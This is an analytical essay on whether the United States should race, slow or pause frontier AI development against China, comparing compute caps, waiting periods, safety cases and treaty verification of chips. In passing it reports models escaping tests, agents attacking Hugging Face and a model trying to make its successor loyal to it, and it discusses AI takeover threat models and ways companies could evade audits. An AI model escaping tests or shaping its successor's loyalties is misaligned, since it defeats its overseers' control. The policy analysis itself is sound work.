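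The state-backed newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China in an editorial (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang told the newspaper that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also trying to restrict its chips and widen the American lead (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. In an interview with Qi, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so.

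Xiang has identified a real tension in Amodei's plan, even though a state-backed newspaper is a poor guide to what Chinese officials privately believe and China has an obvious interest in buying better chips. Export controls might give the United States something to bargain with, as Anthropic hopes, but they also give China a reason to see safety talks as another way to hold it back. The controls have not ruled out all cooperation. In November Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

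### How the ranking affects the race

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why a government might race even if it took AI takeover seriously. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it should build superintelligence. But if it considers Chinese dominance less than half as bad, and China could keep control of its AI, the United States should not build it.

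Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied the same problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, but taking care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less care it took, the greater the chance of disaster. A team's "enmity" is 0 if it would be as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster.

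Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader's head start is 30% of the progress it would give up to be fully safe. If enmity is 1, the leader can reach only 30% of full safety before its rival would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can reach 60% of full safety, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is below 0.3, the leader can be completely safe.

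The model supports Anthropic's view that a larger lead allows more caution. It also suggests that describing a rival's victory as equivalent to extinction makes the race more dangerous if governments believe it. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. The last result casts doubt on the hope that openness alone will calm a race, although real governments, unlike the teams in the model, can negotiate.

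The next table uses invented numbers to show how each country's choice might affect the other's. It gives the chances of AI takeover and Chinese victory for each combination of choices.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | AI takeover 2%, Chinese victory 0% | AI takeover 10%, Chinese victory 50% |
| **United States races** | AI takeover 10%, Chinese victory 0% | AI takeover 25%, Chinese victory 20% |

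If China holds back, the United States should too, because racing would add eight percentage points to the risk of AI takeover without preventing anything. If China races, the best American choice depends on how bad the two outcomes are. The following table gives the expected harm in that case.

| Badness of AI takeover | Badness of Chinese victory | Harm if the US races | Harm if the US holds back | Better choice |
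|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 60 | Race |
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 35 | Either |
| 100 | 20 | 29 | 20 | Hold back |

With these numbers, if China races, the United States should race too only if Chinese victory is more than half as bad as AI takeover. But the size of the estimated risks matters as much as their ranking. If the chance of AI takeover when both countries race were 40% instead of 25%, racing would make sense only if Chinese victory were worse than AI takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger could be even higher, because they expect that automating AI research at full speed would, by default, cause people to lose control.

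The table also leaves out the value the United States might place on winning. If racing alone gave it a 50% chance of winning, and it valued winning at more than 16 on the table's scale, it would race even if China held back. China could reason the same way. The two countries would then no longer face a trust dilemma, because each would race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

The ranking therefore bears mainly on the fourth premise, that the added risk of AI takeover matters less than the protection racing provides. The argument also depends on questions of fact, including whether a lead would be decisive, whether American speed would keep China from dominating, and how much racing would raise the risk of AI takeover. The second premise, that Chinese control would be much worse than American control, depends partly on values and partly on the factual question of how well American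 institutions would restrain the winner.

Even for the fourth premise, a general ranking of human takeover against AI takeover is too crude, because racing reduces only the risk of human takeover by Chinese actors and could increase the risk of one by American actors. Someone who thinks human takeover is the worse outcome, but expects it to come from Washington or an American company, has little reason to want the United States to race.

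## Whether to pause frontier AI development

A country that decides against racing can pause AI development alone, join China and others in a verified pause, or continue at a slower pace. The table gives the likely effects of each option.

| | AI takeover | Power concentration in the United States | An authoritarian state in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Less likely to begin in America, but developers elsewhere continue | Companies lose power and the government gains it | More likely with every month |
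| Verified pause | Much less likely while the pause lasts | Depends on who enforces the pause | Little change, unless China cheats or catches up |
| Pacing | Less likely, by an amount that depends on the time gained | Companies keep most of their power, under closer supervision | Little change, if the slowdown is shorter than the American lead |

Few people defend a lasting unilateral pause by the United States. Even people who mainly fear AI takeover have reason to oppose one, because a misaligned system built in China would endanger Americans too. The harder questions are whether pacing development is enough, and whether a short American pause could lead to a verified pause.

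### Amodei's three steps

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on alignment.

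Pacing AI development already had support inside the companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

Amodei gave two reasons for acting now: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, no more misaligned but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

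1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who can confirm whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls in the meantime.

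Model training would continue throughout the coordinated slowdown. Amodei says the slowdown would let companies keep their commercial advantage and America keep its lead. That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also leaves their leaders in charge of the technology, which matters to anyone who fears those leaders.

### His November and December statements

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if the company came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

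On Sunday 6 December, Anthropic's CEO posted on X that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should pause "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of this were "very low", especially of keeping a pause in place for long, but wrote that "we should try". He also said a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety and alignment, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

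Both statements reject a unilateral pause and treat a global one as unlikely, but they differ on whether a verified pause would be desirable. His worry about authoritarian states doesn't apply if China stops too, but his other two reasons count against any pause. He apparently thinks the extra safety would be worth the delay.

Amodei considers a "global slowdown" more realistic. Democracies would set their pace through regulation, while export controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation would slow China enough for them to do this without falling behind. He also expects China to slow itself down a little, because AI is a political threat to the Communist Party, much as China's technology industry was. The two sides might also negotiate some limits, such as a ban on the most horrific military uses. This would require much less trust than a verified pause, but several separate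 efforts would all have to work.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, would pause first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that AI research and development should stop as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

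The argument for the United States going first is that each country may be waiting for the other. If so, they are in what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, where even a modest signal could help. But China could drag out the talks while it caught up. American officials would have to decide when slow negotiations had failed, and with a lead of only several months they couldn't wait long.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, the deal the group wants. Under the plan, the United States and China stop training new models, negotiate, and then resume under joint regulation that requires companies to publish their research. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time it needs without fearing that the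 other will cut corners and race ahead.

The group also seriously considers a full pause, which it calls Plan S, and one of its members wrote that this "might even be better than Plan A". But the group thinks even a well-run full pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes its observation that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years. If a full pause also fell apart, the race might resume in worse conditions. The chance that a secret project would succeed would also grow the longer the pause lasted. The group prefers to let AI improve slowly under supervision, provided that more capable models help with safety research and don't add more danger than they remove.

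### How many years alignment needs

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland doubts that researchers will know how to do this with high confidence within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work. He expects that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

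If the United States refuses to let China get ahead, it can delay frontier development for at most roughly its current lead plus any time that export controls and better security add. Suppose the lead is one year and these measures add another. A slowdown among democracies would then be enough if alignment takes 18 months, but if it takes ten years, a deal with China would have to provide at least eight of them. The real lead may be shorter than a year, which would make a deal more important on either estimate.

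Part of the disagreement may be about how much risk to accept. Two extra years might remove most of the danger, as Amodei hopes, but removing nearly all of it might take ten. Someone who considers AI takeover far worse than Chinese dominance would then have reason to wait ten years, while someone who considers them about equally bad might accept two.

Neither Amodei nor Lifland has strong evidence for his timetable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also calls the safety standards that Anthropic presents as a model for the industry "woefully inadequate", though he agrees that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, but the summer's incidents, which the companies'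 own tests did not predict, are a reason to doubt that researchers are close.

Pacing has gained very little time so far. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, which argues for a global treaty, warns that racing ahead to beat China instead might leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

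### How a pause could concentrate power

Davidson, who argued that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, has examined how a pause could lead to a takeover. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he discusses Plan A, a deal that would hold back software while countries went on building data centres. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, progress that would have taken a year without the deal might take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same progress might take a day.

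Whoever secretly broke the deal might then have superintelligence within a week, and a decisive strategic advantage soon after. Fear of this would tempt others to cheat first. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to try.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If AI takeover was already 99% likely, faster progress could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented runaway progress, the deal could create a new danger. Davidson leans towards the opposite design, in which countries stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. He isn't sure it would be safer, partly because software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware.

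Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China. The United States' share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% at the start to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China could also read all the published research. If the deal then failed, China might win the race that followed, and Davidson thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He is still sympathetic to the plan because he expects it to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance.

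Lasting government control is an older worry. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a ban on advanced AI that has no fixed end and lasts more than ten years. Before lifting a temporary pause, officials might demand proof that AI was safe, which nobody knows how to provide. They might also fear the sudden jump in capability that would follow. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the shutdown became part of a permanent phase-out.

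A long ban would also become harder to enforce as computers got cheaper and researchers found more efficient methods. Governments might have to monitor private computers, suppress research and threaten any country that refused to take part. Barnett thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades could plausibly require a global police state, whose practices could outlast the pause.

This is a strong argument against a ban lasting decades, but a weaker one against a two-year pause, during which training a frontier model would still take enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Barnett also relied on his judgement that the case for an AI catastrophe was mostly abstract, and he took GPT-4's good behaviour as a hopeful sign. The incidents of 2026 weaken that judgement because they are more concrete evidence of danger. Barnett accepted that a police state could be the lesser evil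 if a catastrophe was clearly imminent.

Some supporters of a pause want the kind of controls he feared. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed that only researchers with security clearances should have access to advanced AI knowledge, and that sharing it should be a serious crime. Someone replying on the plan's behalf objected that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if they gained political support and the harm could be limited.

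### How a race could concentrate power

The AI Futures Project argues that the AI race is the greater threat to self-government. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until one company or government is far ahead of everyone else, while legislatures and courts would still need months or years to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the default path as a poorly controlled explosion of AI abilities that either ends the world or leaves it under "permanent techno-oligarchy".

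A slower and more public process could prevent some of this. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August that one purpose of Plan A was to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands. Public research would make it harder for a company to train a hidden bias into its models, and no company could keep a new method to itself. The group says everyone worried about concentrated power should prefer its deal, except those who would otherwise hold that power, and it therefore expects the leading AI companies to oppose the deal strongly.

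A race might also bring about the government control that opponents of a pause fear. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects American politicians to intervene once the pace of AI progress alarms them, with or without a deal with China. If nobody has prepared a careful way to intervene by then, politicians might shut down one or two companies, ban new models, or come close to nationalising the industry. Leicht thinks even people who want AI to advance quickly might have reason to support pacing, because it could keep progress slow enough to avoid a crackdown.

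These arguments are most convincing if AI progress becomes fast enough for one developer to get far ahead of the rest. If several companies stay close together, each limits what the others can do, and a badly designed pause could destroy that competition. Leicht made a similar point in March. He called it fortunate that several private companies share the lead, that democracies control most of the supply chain, and that shortages of computing power limit sudden jumps, and he feared that an industry rebuilt after a pause would lack these advantages.

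### Defence, medicine and the cost of delay

Other opponents doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify a pause. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in a letter to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, citing incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped from tests. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) replies that testers caused the Anthropic and Meta incidents by mistakenly connecting the models to the internet. He considers OpenAI's case more serious, but thinks the remedy is better testing.

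Londoño wrote before September, when Anthropic concluded that Claude had been reckless as well. Better testing would therefore fix only part of the problem.

His argument about defence is stronger. Attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead, and a pause would let attackers catch up. This could happen even during a verified pause, if developers behind the frontier could keep improving their models up to the pause's limit. But defenders would also have more time to repair the weaknesses that existing models had found.

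Delay would also lead to deaths. Londoño points out that the new viruses Sanders also cited, which scientists made with the help of AI, kill bacteria and could treat drug-resistant infections. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, notes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Supporters of a slowdown don't deny these benefits. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. A year's delay could lead to a great many deaths, but if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million people on average. Someone who already thinks the chance of extinction is tiny won't expect a pause to lower it by that much.

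### The pause that politicians would pass

Even if a verified pause is the best kind of pause in theory, it might be the wrong thing to campaign for. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, predicted that campaigns of this sort would produce a domestic ban without the international agreement it needs. The campaigns' supporters include people who worry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, and most of these groups have larger lobbies than people who worry about catastrophe. Politicians would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer.

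Leicht considers this second-best pause the worst outcome even for someone who cares only about safety. Money, computing power and talent would move abroad, and AI development would resume where American voters could not influence it. A single country that refused to join could attract the whole industry. He also thought the bill was more likely to discredit safety rules than to pass, because moderate Democrats had called it "idiocy" within hours.

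His warning also applies to Lifland's plan, which begins with a domestic pause and relies on officials to reverse it if China won't cooperate. A pause that voters liked could be hard to lift. But Leicht's political forecast is partly out of date, because he wrote it before the summer's incidents. By November he expected both Congress and the executive to become willing very soon to limit the speed of AI development.

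### Why people who fear human takeover disagree

Under the decision rule, two people who rank the risks the same way can reach opposite conclusions about a pause. Suppose Ana and Ben both think human takeover is twice as bad as AI takeover, and both expect a verified pause to cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 5%. Ana thinks the race would give a few people too much power, so she expects the pause to lower the chance of human takeover from 8% to 5%. Ben is more afraid of the officials who would enforce the pause and of anyone who secretly broke it, so he expects the chance of human takeover to rise from 8% to 12%.

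If each percentage point of AI takeover risk counts as 1 and each point of human takeover risk as 2, Ana expects a benefit of 5 + 6 = 11 from the pause and should support it. Ben expects a benefit of 5 and a harm of 8, so he should oppose it. They disagree only about whether a pause would put more power in the hands of a few people than the race would.

The ranking matters only to someone who accepts Ben's forecasts, under which the pause is worthwhile unless human takeover is more than 1.25 times as bad as AI takeover. Under Ana's forecasts, the pause reduces both risks, so it is worthwhile however they are ranked.

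For someone who mainly fears a Chinese takeover, the case for a verified pause depends on whether inspectors would catch China cheating before it gained a decisive lead. If they would, the pause could be safer than a race that China might win. Otherwise, China could gain that lead while others paused, as it could under a unilateral pause.

Ana and Ben could both change their minds as they learned more. Ben would have more reason to fear the race if one company began to pull far ahead, and a pause should worry Ana more if Congress let the president alone decide when to end it.

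## How a pause would work and who would hold power under it

Whether a pause would put too much power in a few hands depends on what it forbids, who checks compliance and who can end it. Most detailed proposals leave existing models in use and restrict the research that produces better ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the US government could do this. The quickest is to make AI companies spend all their computing power on serving customers until the government can set up a more selective rule.

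### Caps on research computing

AI companies need enormous numbers of chips to test ideas, produce training data and train models. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go to this work. Lifland and colleagues suggest that at least 70% of computing power should serve outside customers and at least 25% should go to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

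A company could get around such a rule by calling ordinary research safety research. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish the results of their safety work and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then pay for all of that work while its rivals shared the benefit. But it might keep its best code out of any experiment it had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

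Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a similar cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by automated AI research, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to agree on something more lasting.

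On the website of the same name, Dean and Larsen explain how outsiders could check the cap:

1. The company logs every job its chips run, including who started it and which data it used.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describes a random sample of the projects it didn't count as capabilities research.
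4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company that had spent 66% of its compute on capabilities and 19% on customers would cut the share for capabilities to 20% and raise the share for customers to 51%. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of these checks, for example by using outside computing power or mislabelling research. But they argue that extra measures would let auditors limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

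Caps should especially appeal to people who fear human takeover, because the same percentage applies to every company, so officials can't easily use a cap to punish one they dislike. However, a company with twice as many chips as a rival can still do twice as much research under a cap.

Compute for extra safety research could come from serving customers as well as from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two sources in an economic model. In the main calculation, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. This suggests that safety research might help a great deal even without a slowdown. But Gan assumes that more compute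 reliably produces useful safety knowledge and limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the results don't show what a pause of many years would achieve.

### Waiting periods

Another approach is to let companies train a new model but make them wait before using it to help build its successor. In Amodei's version, which Lifland quotes and partly supports, the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland and colleagues had suggested nine months.

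annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, explains how such a rule might work. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and the wait would begin on that day. Until it ended, the company could test the model for safety and continue training it, but could not use it for anything else. The wait might start at ten days and rise to 90 as problems became harder to find. In an emergency the auditor could release one model early to deal with a specific incident, such as an attack by another AI, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

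The table gives the AI Futures Project's rough or median estimates of how much time these measures would gain. All of them are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5–5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model |
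| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks until the same two milestones | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress |
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | All other research continues |
| 15% compute cap | About a year until the intelligence explosion | The cap starts in January 2027 |

Lifland thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model themselves and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. These results agree with the group's own, but they come from the same model, so they don't confirm its assumptions.

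A waiting period could also make a human takeover harder, because a company might sell a model to the public before its own researchers could use it. The company would then have less exclusive access to the best AI. But Amodei's proposal, as Lifland quotes it, would not force a company to release the model. It also restricts only work on future models, so an executive could still use a new model during the wait to plan a political campaign. Someone who fears human takeover should prefer annawang's stricter version, which forbids every internal use except safety testing.

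### Permission that depends on a safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a company can take a particular step without exceeding some level of risk. Lifland and colleagues imagine several outside organisations with access to each company similar to an employee's. Each organisation would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a limit, such as 1% a month.

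That limit is extremely lax. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. Lifland and colleagues contrast it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. They use 1% because, in their example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and the United States can reduce this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

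They still think a well-run system of this kind would be the best option. A fixed compute cap would cause most of its delay while models are relatively weak, but delay would be worth more later, when AI is more dangerous and better at helping with safety research. Safety cases would also reward precautions other than delay. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, a compute cap would only slow the company down, while losing the safety case would give the company a strong reason to withdraw the model.

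Safety cases would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors to find low risks, and a government could press them to find high risks at a company it disliked. Bias would be hard to prove. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider safety cases more vulnerable to a malicious government than compute rules, under which a company is either over the limit or not. They would begin with simpler rules and introduce safety cases once there were competent assessors.

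Amodei would rely more on judgement from the start. He wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This fits his broader view that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, and that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he thinks contested decisions are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and that caps are a more promising way to control the pace.

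For now, caps look like a better choice than safety cases, whether one fears a takeover by AI or by people. Safety cases depend on an assessor's judgment, and a company might persuade the assessor that a misaligned model is safe, or a president might persuade the assessor that a critic's model is dangerous. Someone who trusted both the assessors and the government could reasonably prefer safety cases.

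### Finding the chips

A domestic cap needs only American auditors, but an international pause would require the United States and China to check each other. When an interviewer asked whether the United States might pause, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not do the same. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which each side might welcome a deal but doubt that the other would keep it.

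Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out how the checks could work. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would impose the full pause known as Plan S. It measures training in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

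The limit is practical to enforce because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, spies and surprise inspections. Few companies can make such chips, so new chips would be easier to track. Anyone who owned chips with more total computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

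At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds that inspectors could work alongside a company's staff and question them, as inspectors already do at banks and nuclear power plants. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might replace some inspections.

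Even a small share of the world's chips could matter if inspectors missed it. Suppose an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would then need about two years to reach the treaty's limit, so an owner who stayed within the 16-chip rule would pose little danger. But if the world had computing power equal to 20 million H100s and inspectors found 98.5% of it, the remainder would equal 300,000 H100s. One project that controlled all of it could reach the limit in about an hour and complete a training run 1,000 times as large in under six weeks.

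These figures are worst-case assumptions. The missing chips might belong to thousands of owners who could not combine them, and a single site with 300,000 chips would need roughly 400 megawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. Still, the calculation shows why Scher and colleagues care more about the number of unmonitored chips than the percentage. A country that found 98.5% of its rival's chips would still need to know whether the rest were in one place.

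### Detecting secret research

Better algorithms would gradually make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing power by itself.

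Plan S would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would be the most intrusive part of the treaty. Officials who can question any AI researcher about their work could also harass those who criticise the government. But without limits on research, the authorities might eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which would be worse.

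The technology for mutual checks is still incomplete. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and concludes that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing, including work that both countries can trust. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a pause began without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. A government that wants the option of a pause should therefore fund this work now, even if it hopes never to pause.

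### Plan A and Plan S

Plan A and Plan S differ mainly in what follows the initial halt. Plan A would let several companies and countries resume development slowly and in the open, while Plan S would continue the halt until researchers could show that superintelligence was safe to build, which might take decades.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Who may own chips | Companies and countries, which go on building data centres | Anyone, but large numbers must be in monitored facilities |
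| Who checks | The two governments, helped by outsiders who can read the published research | The treaty's inspectors, along with American and Chinese intelligence services |
| Who can relax the limits | The governments that jointly regulate AI | A council that at first includes only the United States and China |
| What deters cheating | Openness, and a plan to destroy computing power if the deal collapses | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the illegal project |

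Plan A's great weakness is the growing stockpile of computing power, which Davidson compares to dry wood. According to Lifland and colleagues, this danger led the AI Futures Project to propose "mutually assured compute destruction", so that a country that broke the deal could not use its stockpile to win the race that followed. The threat has to be credible, but a president who had spent ten years and a large part of the national budget on data centres might refuse to let anyone destroy them.

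Plan S would prevent large training runs but leave existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues accept that this shortens the "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superintelligence after abandoning the treaty. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the use of today's AI.

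### Who could take advantage of a pause

Under either plan, the head of a government with many chips on its territory would be best placed to exploit a pause. Inspectors could report that the leader had expelled them, but they could not defend a data centre against the army. Plan S would make seizing the chips easier in one respect, because the government would know where all the important ones were. The main protection would be the response of other countries, which would have to come within weeks.

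Inspectors would be less dangerous, since they would have no chips of their own. They might still steal secrets for their governments, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information. Under Plan A there would be less to steal, because companies would already be publishing their research, but model weights would still be worth stealing.

The two governments could also collude. Scher and colleagues want few members on the council so that it can act quickly, and they expect it to admit other powerful countries later. Until it does, two leaders could decide when superintelligence is safe enough to build and who should build it. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one condition for ending the halt. If that project were the only one, whoever controlled it might face no rival.

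They reply that the present course is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reason to prefer Plan S to a race that one company wins, but a weaker reason to prefer it to Plan A, which would keep several developers and publish their work.

But Plan A assumes that the companies stay private. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted this, arguing that politicians who believed superintelligence was coming would be unlikely to leave it to companies, and that the US government already has legal powers that might let it take the companies over. If the government did so, Plan A would lose one of its main protections against a usurper, but the limits on AI research could stay the same, so someone who cared only about AI takeover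 might not object.

### Safeguards against each kind of takeover

Openness would help outsiders find both secret loyalties and misalignment. But published algorithms would also help a hidden project, and that risk matters most to someone who fears AI takeover. Lifland and colleagues would publish all AI research under an international deal, but only safety research under a domestic one. Even under a treaty that kept dangerous methods secret, the public could still see inspection results, each country's total computing power and every exception that officials granted.

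Having several developers would protect against a human takeover but would give AI more chances to escape. If each company had a 1% monthly risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one within 17 months would be about 16% with one company and 40% with three. Regulators could keep three companies and hold the total to 16% by limiting each company's monthly risk to a third of 1%. Someone who fears both outcomes should want this stricter limit, even though progress would be slower.

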